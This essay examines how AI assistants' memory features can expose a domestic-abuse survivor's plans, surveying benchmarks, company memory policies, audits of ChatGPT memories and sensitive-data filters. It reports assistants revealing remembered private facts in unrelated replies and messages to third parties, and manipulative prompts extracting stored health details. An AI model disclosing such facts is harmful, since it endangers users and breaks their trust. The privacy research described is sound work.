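A reply can hint at a remembered fact without stating it. The assistant might list three cafés that are all in the user's sister's town, or suggest something gentle "after the time you've been having". A stranger would notice nothing unusual in either reply, but her husband may ask why the cafés are an hour away and what she has been telling the assistant.

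Memory can also shape images. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* describes how the developer Simon Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume and a "Half Moon Bay" sign. When he asked why, ChatGPT answered that he had mentioned being there before.

A remembered fact can affect a reply in ways too slight for a reader to notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect from Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies whether its memory held certain facts, such as a health condition. The classifier caught 14% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. A language model that judged only what the text said caught 8.2% at the same false-alarm rate. A husband reading the replies has no such classifier, but a filter that searches them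 for a stated fact would also miss some of what they reveal.

An assistant may also reveal a remembered fact in a direct answer when someone asks what it knows. The husband might take the phone and type "What do you remember about me?" That isn't resurfacing, because the question asked for the fact. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, with both direct questions and more manipulative prompts. The manipulative prompts could bring out health details that direct questions did not. The memory that users could view contained about 20% less than the researchers found the assistants had stored. A woman who finds nothing about the flat on her memory page therefore can't be certain that a question won't reveal it.

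### Why a model brings up facts nobody asked for

The simplest memory systems include everything they have stored in the model's input for every reply. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts extracted from deployed assistants suggest this is the usual design. The note about the flat would then be in the input whether the woman asks about the weekend or how long to boil an egg.

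The text around the memories can encourage the model to use them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a template that researchers extracted from ChatGPT in September 2025. The template introduces the memories as knowledge about the user that "should be considered in how a response should be constructed".

Other systems select memories first, often by similarity. Software converts each memory and each new message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It then measures how closely the message's list and each memory's list point in the same direction, which is called cosine similarity, and passes on only the memories that score above a threshold. This keeps the memory about the flat out of a chat about eggs. But a question about the weekend resembles a note about going somewhere on Saturday,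 so the note most dangerous to her may also be one of the best matches. Broad questions like "any ideas?" add another risk, because Pulipaka and colleagues warn that broad questions can trigger spurious matches.

Training also affects how a model uses its memories. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that models may overshare because developers train them to be as helpful as possible, and including everything available is one way to appear helpful.

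Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Privacy Collapse*. They created 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant asked permission before using information from elsewhere, such as the user's emails. In the other, it decided for itself what was relevant and used it. They trained copies of six models on one kind of response or the other.

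The copies that learned to decide for themselves became much worse at judging what to disclose. Their accuracy on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios about appropriate sharing, fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models. On CIMemories, which tests remembered facts, it fell by about 15%. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5% for the copies that learned to ask first.

Training on conversations about emotional situations had a similar effect, cutting PrivacyLens accuracy by 24.3% in GPT-4o mini and 20.4% in GPT-4.1 mini, while training on school maths problems barely changed accuracy. Scores on a separate safety test moved by at most 2%. Making an assistant more sympathetic, which many survivors would want, could therefore also make it less discreet without the usual tests showing a problem. The experiment used small training runs on existing models, so it can't show how much of this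 happens when OpenAI or Anthropic trains an assistant to use memory.

### When a flow of information fits its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. A woman's account of being choked fits in a message to her doctor but not in one to her landlord. On this view, a system can't permanently sort remembered facts into private and public, because whether a fact belongs in a reply depends on the recipient and the purpose.

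When the woman asks about the weekend, a reminder that she is moving on Saturday may be useful if she is alone. If her husband is reading over her shoulder, the reminder reveals the move to the one person who must not know about it. Nothing in the model's input distinguishes these two situations. A developer could label each memory with the audience it suits, but the label would help only if the system could detect who was looking at the screen.

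### What CIMemories measured

Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories to test whether models respect contextual integrity when they use remembered facts. They invented ten people, using software to give each one a name, age and address and to draw three life events from a list that includes divorce and promotion. For each event, a language model then wrote seven facts in each of nine areas of life, such as health, housing and money. Some generations failed, which left each person with about 147 facts.

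The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each requiring a message to a particular recipient, such as a loan officer or a landlord. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It did this ten times as each of three characters based on surveys of attitudes to privacy: one distrustful of organisations, one who weighed costs against benefits, and one unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only when all the answers agreed, which limited the test to fairly clear cases. An average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

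Each model then received a task and all the facts about a person, and wrote the message five times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, marked which facts each message stated. The violation rate is the share of facts that appeared at least once in a message where they didn't belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate over five runs | Completeness |
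|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o revealed the least but also left out the most information the recipient needed. Models tended to recognise which area of life a task concerned and then share too much from that area. When GPT-5 wrote to the leader of a support group, it revealed 25% of the relationship facts it should have withheld and included about the same share of those the task required. In other cases, a model gave a divorce case number to a human resources department and told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence.

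Violations also increased with use. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the same prompt produced different leaks on different runs. If a fact has probability p of appearing in each reply, its chance of appearing at least once in n independent replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a probability of 1%, that is about 40% over 50 replies. If a woman tests her assistant with one question about the weekend and the reply doesn't mention her sister, she still has little evidence about whether later replies will.

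In a further experiment, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts fixed and added more inappropriate ones to memory. Violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same. This is some of the best support in these tests for keeping disclosures out of memory, since tasks that didn't need the extra facts were completed just as fully without them. Giving GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions was less effective, because it reduced violations but also led the model to leave out more of what the task required.

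### When the partner is the recipient

CIMemories measures what a model writes to someone else on the user's behalf, so its rates don't estimate how often a husband would see something on his wife's screen. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also covers messages to third parties, and tests whether models hold back remembered preferences that don't suit the recipient.

A partner can be the third party, though. The recipients in CIMemories include a spouse, an ex-partner negotiating shared responsibilities with the user, and a coordinator for custody visits. If the woman asks an assistant to tell her husband who is collecting their daughter on Saturday, the assistant could write in the draft that she will be at her sister's. She would probably catch this if she read the draft, but she may not get the chance if the assistant sends the email itself. In a small demonstration, Jarin and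 colleagues found that Gemini leaked stored information, including highly sensitive details, to outside email recipients at a rate of 31.9%.

The list of life events in CIMemories includes being a survivor of domestic violence, but the paper doesn't report results for that event separately. It is one of 36 events, and the ten people had only three each, so it may never have come up. Another weakness is that GPT-5, one of the models under test, decided what was appropriate when the data was labeled. DeepSeek-R1 counted a fact only if the message stated it explicitly and in full, so it would not have counted a hint about the sister's town.

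### Replies on the user's own screen

PersistBench is closer to the scene on the sofa because it tests replies to the user. Its main privacy measure is cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of the user's life influences an answer about an unrelated part. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for a similar fault, inserting personal details into answers to questions that don't call for them.

Pulipaka and colleagues ran 18 models on 200 cases of possible leakage, each with 4 to 16 memories and one new question. A model failed a case if memory clearly and inappropriately influenced at least one of three replies. The median failure rate was 53%, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro 59.5%. Memories about romantic relationships were among those that leaked most. They influenced answers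 in more than half of the cases that paired them with a question about private thoughts.

Those rates overstate what a typical user would see. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. When they swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.2's low rate shows that a model can ignore most irrelevant memories. However, GPT-5.2 also failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of the cases that called for them, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

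For the woman on the sofa, the larger problem is that PersistBench counts a memory as leakage only if it is irrelevant to the question. Her move on Saturday is relevant to a question about the weekend, since an assistant without that memory might suggest a long hike on the day she needs to carry boxes. "Since you're moving to your sister's on Saturday" could therefore count as a correct use of memory, and a model could score perfectly on the benchmark while still telling her husband where she is going.

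### Attempts to make models hold back

Methods that reduce irrelevant mentions have the same limitation. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual flat list of memories with groups under headings such as health, finance and schedule, and let the software add headings where the standard ones didn't fit. Across seven models, this cut leakage on PersistBench by an average of 8.8 percentage points and slightly improved the use of helpful memories. But the gain comes from steering the model to the heading that matches the question. A note about moving on the 14th would probably go under "schedule", where the model should look when someone asks about the weekend, so the note could still appear in the reply.

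Stricter selection of memories has a much larger effect and a much higher cost.

| Change to how the system selects memories | Leakage | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.5 (Hannoon and colleagues) | From 56.2% to 24.4% | From 23.3% to 71.3% |
| Similarity threshold raised from 0 to 0.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | From 50% to 0% | From 20% to 97% |
| A second model chooses the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | From 50% to 31% | From 19% to 27% |

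At the highest threshold, the assistant rarely mentions an unrelated fact because it rarely receives any facts, so this setting has nearly the same effect as turning memory off.

SelfCI, a training method introduced in *It Takes Two* (2026), targets the model itself. It starts from a definition of ideal behaviour. Let A be the information a task T needs, and D the information that would be inappropriate to disclose. The model's replies should then follow the same probability distribution whether or not D is in its input:

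π(reply | A, D, T) = π(reply | A, T)

The model first writes explanations of why each item in A should be shared and each item in D withheld. One copy of the model is given the explanations for sharing, another is given the explanations for withholding, and both act as teachers. Training then moves the model towards wording to which both teachers assign high probability, so that it completes the task without the extra disclosure. *It Takes Two* reports that SelfCI consistently did better than rival training methods at completing tasks while disclosing little, and that this advantage extended to settings where private information had accumulated.

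Such training could help with messages to a landlord or an employer, where the task names the recipient. For the weekend question, someone would first have to decide whether Saturday's move belongs in A or D. It belongs in A if the woman is alone and in D if her husband is beside her, and the model cannot learn which is true from training on the text of the conversation. If the disclosure had never entered memory, the model would not have to make that judgement.

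### Outputs that appear without a question

Some products offer users a summary of their past conversations. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes an optional recap of the main themes in a user's 2025 conversations. Eligible users saw an entry point on the home screen if they had both saved memories and chat history turned on. The recap opened only when someone tapped the entry point or asked ChatGPT for it, which anyone holding the phone could do. It then stayed in the account as a conversation until someone deleted it.

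A high-level recap might leave out the sister's address and the date, but a husband who read it could still learn that his wife had spent the autumn asking about custody and changing locks. The recap also drew on past chats, except temporary ones, as well as saved memories, so a default exclusion that covered only memory might not have kept her disclosures out of it.

A partner with access to the user's phone can see the user's memories, even though an OpenAI team lead told Axios in 2025 that "your memories are only visible to you."

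A recap can also hurt a survivor when nobody else sees it. According to Axios, Facebook once showed the blogger Eric Meyer an automatic "Year in Review" with pictures of his smiling daughter, who had recently died of cancer. He called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty". A cheerful summary of the year in which a woman left a violent husband could hurt her in much the same way, even if she is alone and safe when she opens it.

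A remembered fact is harder to notice in a web search, because the user doesn't choose the search terms. If the user asks for weekend ideas, ChatGPT might use what it remembers to search for events in her sister's town on the 14th. If the app displays the search terms or the pages it found, the husband could see the town's name before the reply appears. The links would still show it even if the reply never mentioned her sister.

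## What developers say their assistants leave out of memory

AI companies use help pages, privacy notices and product announcements to explain what their assistants save. The published rules of six companies differ widely, and none mentions abuse by a partner. How each assistant would handle the woman's message about her husband, her sister's flat and the 14th therefore depends on how the company's software applies broader terms such as "health" and "sensitive".

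### Sensitive subjects by default

Anthropic and Microsoft both say their assistants leave sensitive subjects out of memory by default. Under the rule Anthropic announced in August 2026, Claude does not save topics related to "personal or sensitive subject matter" unless the user changes a setting. Anthropic's examples are health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas".

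As of August 2026, Microsoft said in its privacy FAQ for its assistant, Copilot, that Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data". It also said that it designed Copilot not to personalise replies on the basis of certain sensitive topics, and that it filters sensitive content out of what Copilot takes from past conversations. These last two claims don't quite match the first, because they are about use rather than storage. If only they held, Copilot could keep a note about the choking and not bring it up.

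Microsoft also uses Copilot conversations to personalise advertising if the user's settings allow it. Microsoft doesn't repeat the exception for sensitive topics in its passage on ads, so it is unclear whether a woman's conversation about changing the locks could lead to a locksmith's ad on a screen her husband can see.

Google lists no subjects that its assistant, Gemini, leaves out of memory. With memory on, Gemini "may use sensitive info that you provided in your chats" to personalise its replies, according to a section of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* updated on October 26, 2026. Google suggests a temporary chat for anything the user doesn't want Gemini to remember. In August 2025 Google began rolling out a new setting for Gemini's use of past chats, which was on by default but was not initially available in the EU or Britain (9to5Google, 2025). Google says it relies on the user's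 consent for memory where EU or UK data protection law applies.

Google has a rule about how Gemini uses sensitive information. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced a feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps. Google says Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss such data if the user asks. This might stop Gemini from concluding from a pharmacy receipt in the woman's email that she had been injured. It wouldn't obviously stop Gemini from mentioning the 14th, because she stated the date herself and Gemini wouldn't have to assume anything. Her husband could also get an answer by asking, since Gemini would take him for her.

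Vibe, the assistant made by the French company Mistral AI, may save health information that seems useful, such as a peanut allergy, according to the company's *What is the Memories feature?* page as of June 2026. Mistral AI explains that it doesn't exclude sensitive subjects because it can't always reliably tell sensitive data from other data. It therefore requires users to consent to the processing of sensitive data before they can use the memory feature.

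That admission also applies to the other companies' rules, because a default exclusion works only as well as the software recognises what it should exclude. Anthropic and Microsoft may have better filters than Mistral AI, or they may be more willing to promise an exclusion with an imperfect filter. Their descriptions of the rules don't include error rates, so readers can't tell which.

xAI added a memory feature to its assistant, Grok, in April 2025, in a beta version that it did not offer in the EU or the UK, according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025). Users could delete single memories or turn the feature off, The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses* reported. But xAI's consumer FAQ (2025), dated May 12, doesn't discuss the feature or what Grok leaves out of memory. In the FAQ's passage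 on training, xAI asks users not to share "any personal or sensitive information" in their questions.

Microsoft likewise advises Copilot users not to provide sensitive data they don't want it to use for the purposes it describes. A survivor can't easily follow this advice and still get the help she came for. She has to tell the assistant roughly what she is leaving and whether she is likely to come back before it can tell her which papers to take.

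### OpenAI's promise and its later wording

When OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, it said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked. In September 2026, an OpenAI help page about the 2025 recap still said that the company trains ChatGPT not to proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks.

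OpenAI's main page on memory has no such sentence. On October 29, 2026, the page included the warning that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". OpenAI advised users to review their settings, and to use a temporary chat without personalisation when they didn't want a conversation to feed into memory. Garimella had noted similar wording by June in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*

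The wording alone doesn't show that the promise was dropped or that ChatGPT behaves differently, because both statements can be true. Training a model not to do something makes it less likely to do it, and a company that knows its model sometimes fails may reasonably warn users. Sensitive information can also appear in memory because a user asked ChatGPT to save it, which the promise always allowed. Finding out whether ChatGPT keeps the promise requires tests of what it has stored.

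The word "remembering" is also less clear than it was in 2024, when ChatGPT's memory was only a list of separate notes. The promise then clearly meant that ChatGPT would not add a note about someone's health unless she asked. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT has proactively remembered an injury if it now uses an old conversation about the injury to answer a new question. If the promise covers only the list of notes, a disclosure of abuse could influence later replies without breaking it.

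Remembered health information can be useful, so a company might hesitate to keep all of it out of memory. Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads OpenAI's work on personalisation, told Axios in July 2025 that she had asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT, which had her health history in memory, recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Wadsworth Kaplan may have asked ChatGPT to remember her history, so this example doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

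OpenAI is stricter with customers in regulated fields. It turns the newer version of memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in business accounts with a regulated workspace. Administrators can make it available, but OpenAI tells them that its agreement on handling patients' data doesn't cover the feature and that nobody should enter patients' health information while using it. So for these customers, OpenAI doesn't rely on the model to leave health information out of memory.

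### Which subjects the companies name

The table compares the rules as the companies published them. OpenAI has two rows because of its two statements.

| Company and date of the page | Sensitive subjects by default | Subjects named | Can the user choose to include them? | Never stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Left out | Health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity, "other similar areas" | Yes, with one setting for all of them | Government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers, immigration status |
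| Microsoft, August 2026 | Left out | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation, health, politics | Only health, through a separate feature | No separate list |
| OpenAI, recap page, September 2026 | Not remembered unasked | Health details | Yes, by asking ChatGPT to remember something | No list |
| OpenAI, memory page, October 2026 | Can appear in memory | None | No separate choice | No list |
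| Google, October 2026 | Gemini may use them | None | No separate choice | No list |
| Mistral AI, June 2026 | Vibe may save them | Health, as something it may save | Consent is a condition of having memory | Social security numbers, banking data |
| xAI, May 2025 | Not addressed | None | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Many of the subjects that Anthropic and Microsoft name, including health, ethnicity, religion and politics, are also in Article 9 of the GDPR, the European privacy law. Neither company lists crime victim status, which Connecticut and Oregon added to their definitions of sensitive data. A developer that started from those two states' laws would have a category for at least some disclosures of abuse.

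Neither company presents its list of examples as complete, though. Anthropic's "other similar areas" and Microsoft's "other sensitive data" could easily include violence at home. Most people would call a message about being choked by one's husband personal and sensitive, and a language model applying Anthropic's description would probably classify it that way. There is also a reasonable case for open wording, because a fixed list would always miss something, and software that follows a general description can respond to a disclosure that nobody anticipated.

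However, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rule covers abuse. If Claude saved a note about the choking, Anthropic could call it an error or say that abuse was never one of the "similar areas", and the published wording would fit either answer. A survivor deciding whether to type the message therefore can't tell whether the rule would keep it out of memory. Those labelling examples for the filter may have more detailed instructions, but if those also leave out abuse, each labeller has to decide alone whether "he takes my car keys" is sensitive or just a complaint.

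Anthropic's rule has another gap, in what Claude does save. Its list of everyday context includes the people and places in a user's life, which covers a sister's flat. Anthropic described the older memory system, which some business customers still have, as focused on work-related context such as projects and communication preferences, which wouldn't include the flat. So the 2026 update gives survivors a stated protection for sensitive subjects, but it also brought relatives' addresses within the declared purpose of Claude's memory.

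Microsoft's description of what Copilot remembers has a similar problem, because it includes the user's goals along with their name and interests. Moving out by the 14th is a goal, and software that hasn't linked it to violence could save it as one.

### One setting for every sensitive subject

Under Anthropic's rule, a user can choose to have Claude remember sensitive topics, either in the memory settings or from a notice that Claude shows the first time it declines to save one. Claude then saves new information on these topics, showing a notice each time, but doesn't go back to earlier conversations. If the user turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. For business accounts, memory and sensitive topics are both off by default. Even after an employer allows sensitive topics, Claude saves nothing on them for an employee until that employee opts in.

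This is close to a default exclusion, assuming Claude treats abuse as sensitive. A survivor who lives safely on her own could turn the setting on and stop explaining her situation. She would first have to describe it once more, because Claude wouldn't recover what she said before.

The problem is that one setting covers everything. Anthropic's example is a gluten allergy, which Claude can take into account when it suggests recipes. Suppose the woman turned the setting on for her allergy in September, and in November asks for help leaving her husband. She has already agreed, in effect, to let Claude remember the choking, though she had only the allergy in mind. The notice gives her a chance to catch this, if she sees it before her husband does. She could then delete that one entry, or turn off the setting and lose the allergy as well.

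Microsoft says it won't use sensitive data to personalise replies, with an exception for health. With the user's permission, Copilot Health can draw on her conversations, her health profile and any records or devices she connects. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, but it would still cover the woman's injuries if she described them in Copilot Health. Copilot could then remember them as a health matter, and a sore throat after being choked may be the kind of symptom someone would enter.

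OpenAI's original promise depends on a request about a particular fact. A survivor could ask ChatGPT to remember her allergy without agreeing to anything else, which suits her better than a general setting. But it isn't always obvious what counts as a request. If she writes "help me keep track of what he does, with dates", she may want a record for a lawyer within that one conversation, but ChatGPT could take this as an explicit instruction to save each incident to memory.

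Mistral AI's arrangement gives her the least choice of these. If she wants the assistant to remember her recipes, she has to accept that it may also remember her injuries. Her only alternative is to go without the Memories feature, which is off until she enables it. According to Mistral AI's *Memories*, the company is now replacing the feature with one called Knowledge, which stores "a broader range of information".

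### What a user can't add even by asking

Some information never enters Claude's memory, whatever the settings. The help page lists government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. Anthropic says Claude will tell the user when it can't save something for this reason. The list in the August announcement leaves out financial account numbers and adds anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy.

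These exclusions would protect a few parts of some disclosures. If a woman's right to stay in the country depends on her marriage, Claude won't save her immigration status. It also shouldn't save the number of the bank account she has just opened. But it could save that she opened one, which may be enough to alert her husband.

"Criminal history" normally means offences a person has committed, so a man who tells Claude that he has a conviction for assaulting his wife can expect it never to save that. His wife has no equivalent guarantee when she tells Claude about the assault. Her account may count as a sensitive subject, but that protection is only a default. It is also unclear whether "criminal history" includes someone else's. If she writes that her husband has a conviction for violence, Claude might treat this as his criminal history and leave it out, or treat it as a fact about a person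 in her life.

The list shows that Anthropic is willing to keep certain subjects out of memory even when users want them remembered. Anthropic could add abuse to the list. That would protect a woman who had turned on sensitive topics so that Claude would remember her allergy, but it would also take the choice away from survivors who want Claude to remember the abuse, including those whose former partners can no longer reach their accounts.

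The permanent exclusions at other companies have less to do with abuse. Mistral AI says it designed Vibe not to remember social security numbers or banking data, and warns that the memory feature may make mistakes. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini refuses a user's request to save something if Google's systems detect a possible violation of the company's terms of service. That rule is meant to prevent misuse. It gives Gemini no reason to refuse to save a woman's statement that her husband hurts her, since the statement shouldn't violate the terms.

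### The woman's message under each rule

The message about the packing list contains two kinds of information, which the rules treat differently. The first is that her husband chokes her. Claude and Copilot should leave this out of memory if their software classifies it as health information or something similarly sensitive. If the promise on the recap page applies and the model treats choking as a health detail, ChatGPT should not save it unless she asks. Gemini may use it, and Vibe may save it if it seems useful for later conversations. xAI's FAQ gives no basis for predicting what Grok would do.

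The second is that she is going to her sister's flat on the 14th. None of the six companies describes an exclusion that clearly applies to a relative's address or a travel date. The flat could stay out of memory if the software treats the whole message as sensitive because it mentions the choking. Microsoft's filter on "content" from past conversations and Anthropic's rule on "topics" might both work this way. But Claude also files what it remembers by topic, so it could leave out the violence and still put the move in a file about family or travel. Neither company explains whether a sensitive sentence also keeps the sentences around it out of memory.

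The second kind matters more for her safety. Her husband already knows that he chokes her, but he doesn't know about the flat or the date. A rule that removed only the choking would leave both in memory, where he could find them. It would also remove the one fact from which the assistant could tell that the others need care. A model that later received only the note about the move would have no reason to treat it differently from a note about a holiday.

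If she never mentions the violence and spreads her plan over four ordinary conversations, as in the earlier example, the rules on sensitive subjects don't apply. Mistral AI also says that Vibe saves only what users state explicitly and doesn't infer anything further from their messages. Under that rule, Vibe could save each of the four facts, but it shouldn't add a note that she seems to be leaving her husband.

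## Whether sensitive facts stay out in practice

ChatGPT users can ask OpenAI for a copy of their data, which for a time included the notes ChatGPT had saved about them. Two audits of copies that users donated to researchers are the best evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise that ChatGPT would not remember sensitive information unless asked. Both cover the older saved memories, not the continuously updated memory that OpenAI introduced in June 2026.

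### What ChatGPT saved from real conversations

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. The researchers searched the participants' files for uses of the tool that wrote to memory, then traced each saved note back to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 notes across 65 of the 80 people.

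To find out which users had asked ChatGPT to save something, they searched those messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". Only 84 messages (4%) contained such a request, so ChatGPT had apparently saved notes from the other 96% without being asked. The search could have missed requests in other words or languages, and about two-thirds of the participants lived outside the United States. But in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used trigger phrases in four languages, allowed for misspellings, and got almost the same figure, 95%.

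GPT-4o then labelled the notes using the GDPR's definitions. It found special-category data, such as health or religion, in 7% of notes, and 54% of participants had at least one such note. The 54% must refer to the 65 people with notes, because the paper also reports ordinary personal data for 91% of participants, and 91% of the full 80 would be 73 people, more than the number who had notes. Health was the most common kind of special-category data.

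Seven per cent of the notes is about 140, more than the 84 that users had asked ChatGPT to save. If the labels are right, ChatGPT must have saved several dozen sensitive notes without being asked, even if every request was for a sensitive one.

GPT-4o's labels are the weak point. Two of the researchers checked 100 notes in English and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. That average combines two questions, whether a note contained personal data and whether it contained special-category data, so it doesn't show how reliable the 7% figure for special-category data is. When a category is this rare, a modest rate of false positives can account for much of the count.

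The sample was small, and nearly three-quarters of the participants were men. A woman whose husband checks her phone may also be less likely than most people to download her chats and give them to researchers. The study had no category for abuse, and the GDPR's special categories cover only parts of a disclosure of abuse, such as an injury.

Garimella ran a larger audit that did include abuse among its labels. Of about 1,200 people who donated files, 766 had at least one saved memory, for a total of 12,112 memories. The users came from India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. GPT-5 labelled the memories and put 84 of them, from 46 users, in a highly sensitive group. This group covers domestic violence along with trauma, addiction, mental-health crises, immigration status, financial distress and signs that the user is a minor.

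That is 0.7% of the notes and 6% of the users. Garimella gives no separate count for domestic violence, so the group could contain many such notes or none. The blog post hasn't been peer-reviewed, and Garimella warns that the results, from a first pass that took a few hours, may not be fully correct.

Some notes that could endanger a survivor might also fall outside the highly sensitive group. GPT-5 found identifying information about other people in 703 notes, and Garimella's examples include the behaviour of ex-partners. Another 29 notes gave a location as precise as a postcode or address. A note about the sister's flat could be that precise and still not count as highly sensitive.

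Neither audit gives a failure rate, because both counted only what ChatGPT saved, not what it could have saved. Saving 84 highly sensitive statements out of 100 would mean that ChatGPT's training had achieved very little, whereas saving 84 out of 10,000 would mean that ChatGPT had left out more than 99% of them.

Zaman and Hoque come closer to a comparison, because they labelled conversations as well as memories. Their data seem to overlap with Garimella's, since both studies report 766 users with memories. Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or drug use, made up 8.1% of health disclosures in conversations and 4.7% in memory. The share for symptoms fell further, from 16% to 4.3%.

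ChatGPT may have been leaving out some sensitive facts, as OpenAI intended. But the shares would also fall if it tended to save lasting facts rather than passing complaints, and Dash and colleagues found signs that it did. Among notes that described a user's state of mind, 73% recorded a desire or goal and only 14% an emotion. This could be dangerous for a woman planning to leave her husband, because ChatGPT might save that she wants to move out but not that she is frightened.

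### Tests with planted facts

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues invented two people, gave each 83 kinds of personal information, and planted these facts using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. Because they planted the facts themselves, they knew exactly what each assistant could have saved.

In one version of the test, the user mentioned these facts while asking for ordinary help. In the other, the user pasted in an email or document that contained the facts along with words such as "remember", then asked the assistant to summarise or rewrite it. The researchers then deleted the chats, read the memory page where there was one, and asked the assistant about each fact. The last column of the table shows how often the assistant acknowledged saving a "sensitive event", which includes divorce, bankruptcy and domestic violence.

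| Assistant | Facts stored from ordinary conversation | Facts stored from pasted text | Sensitive events acknowledged as saved from pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% | 75.0% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% | 100% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% | 100% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% | 16.7% |

ChatGPT stored 91% of the health facts and all of the sensitive events from ordinary conversation. These presumably included the one about domestic violence, although the paper groups domestic violence with sexual assault under a description loose enough to include harassment. Gemini stored none of the sensitive events from ordinary conversation but all of them from pasted text.

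The most direct result on abuse comes from a preliminary test with 12 facts, one of which was an experience of domestic violence. ChatGPT stored all 12 from pasted text, and Replika stored all 12 however the user presented them. Claude stored nine. Copilot stored 11 when the request came in a separate message and eight when it came in the same one. The paper doesn't list the facts that Claude and Copilot left out.

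OpenAI's promise lets ChatGPT save sensitive facts on request, and ChatGPT may have treated the word "remember" in the pasted text as a request. The result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. But a survivor could accidentally trigger the same behaviour by pasting in a text from her husband that says "Remember what happens if you leave" and asking how to answer it.

One planted fact is not enough to estimate a rate. The Claude results also predate the rule on sensitive subjects that Anthropic announced in August, so they don't test it.

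*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, describes HealthJev, which tests whether restricted health facts from simulated conversations enter memory. HealthJev doesn't specifically cover abuse or repeated writes to memory. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) introduces a benchmark that varies whether the user has consented to the use of private facts. None of these studies, including the audit of Claude, Gemini and Copilot, measures how often an assistant saves a disclosure of partner abuse.

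### How a filter works and where it fails

In ChatGPT's older design, the model that answered the user also decided what to save. Dash and colleagues cite a leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions, which barred the model from storing sensitive data such as health or religion unless the user asked. A developer can instead add a classifier, a separate model that checks what the user wrote against a list of protected categories. If it finds a match, the software stops the model from saving to memory.

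Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, built such a filter and tested how well four models could apply it. Its 15 categories were based on what 146 people said they had wanted an assistant to forget. One category, "adverse life events and traumatic experiences", includes being a victim of harm. Three researchers labelled 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic, and the majority label counted as correct.

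Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at finding protected information. It found 94.4% of the true cases (its recall), and 66.4% of its labels were correct (its precision). Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that the researchers ran locally in their prototype, missed nearly one case in five. These figures cover all 15 categories, and the paper doesn't test abuse separately.

Unclear category boundaries account for some of the misses. Gemini found 98.4% of the cases on which all three researchers agreed, but only 88.6% of those on which one dissented. The researchers disagreed most often about adverse life events and trauma, for example over whether a severe workplace injury counted. Indirect wording is likely to cause misses too. A woman who writes "he gets like that when he's tired" gives the filter much less evidence of abuse than one who writes that her husband chokes her.

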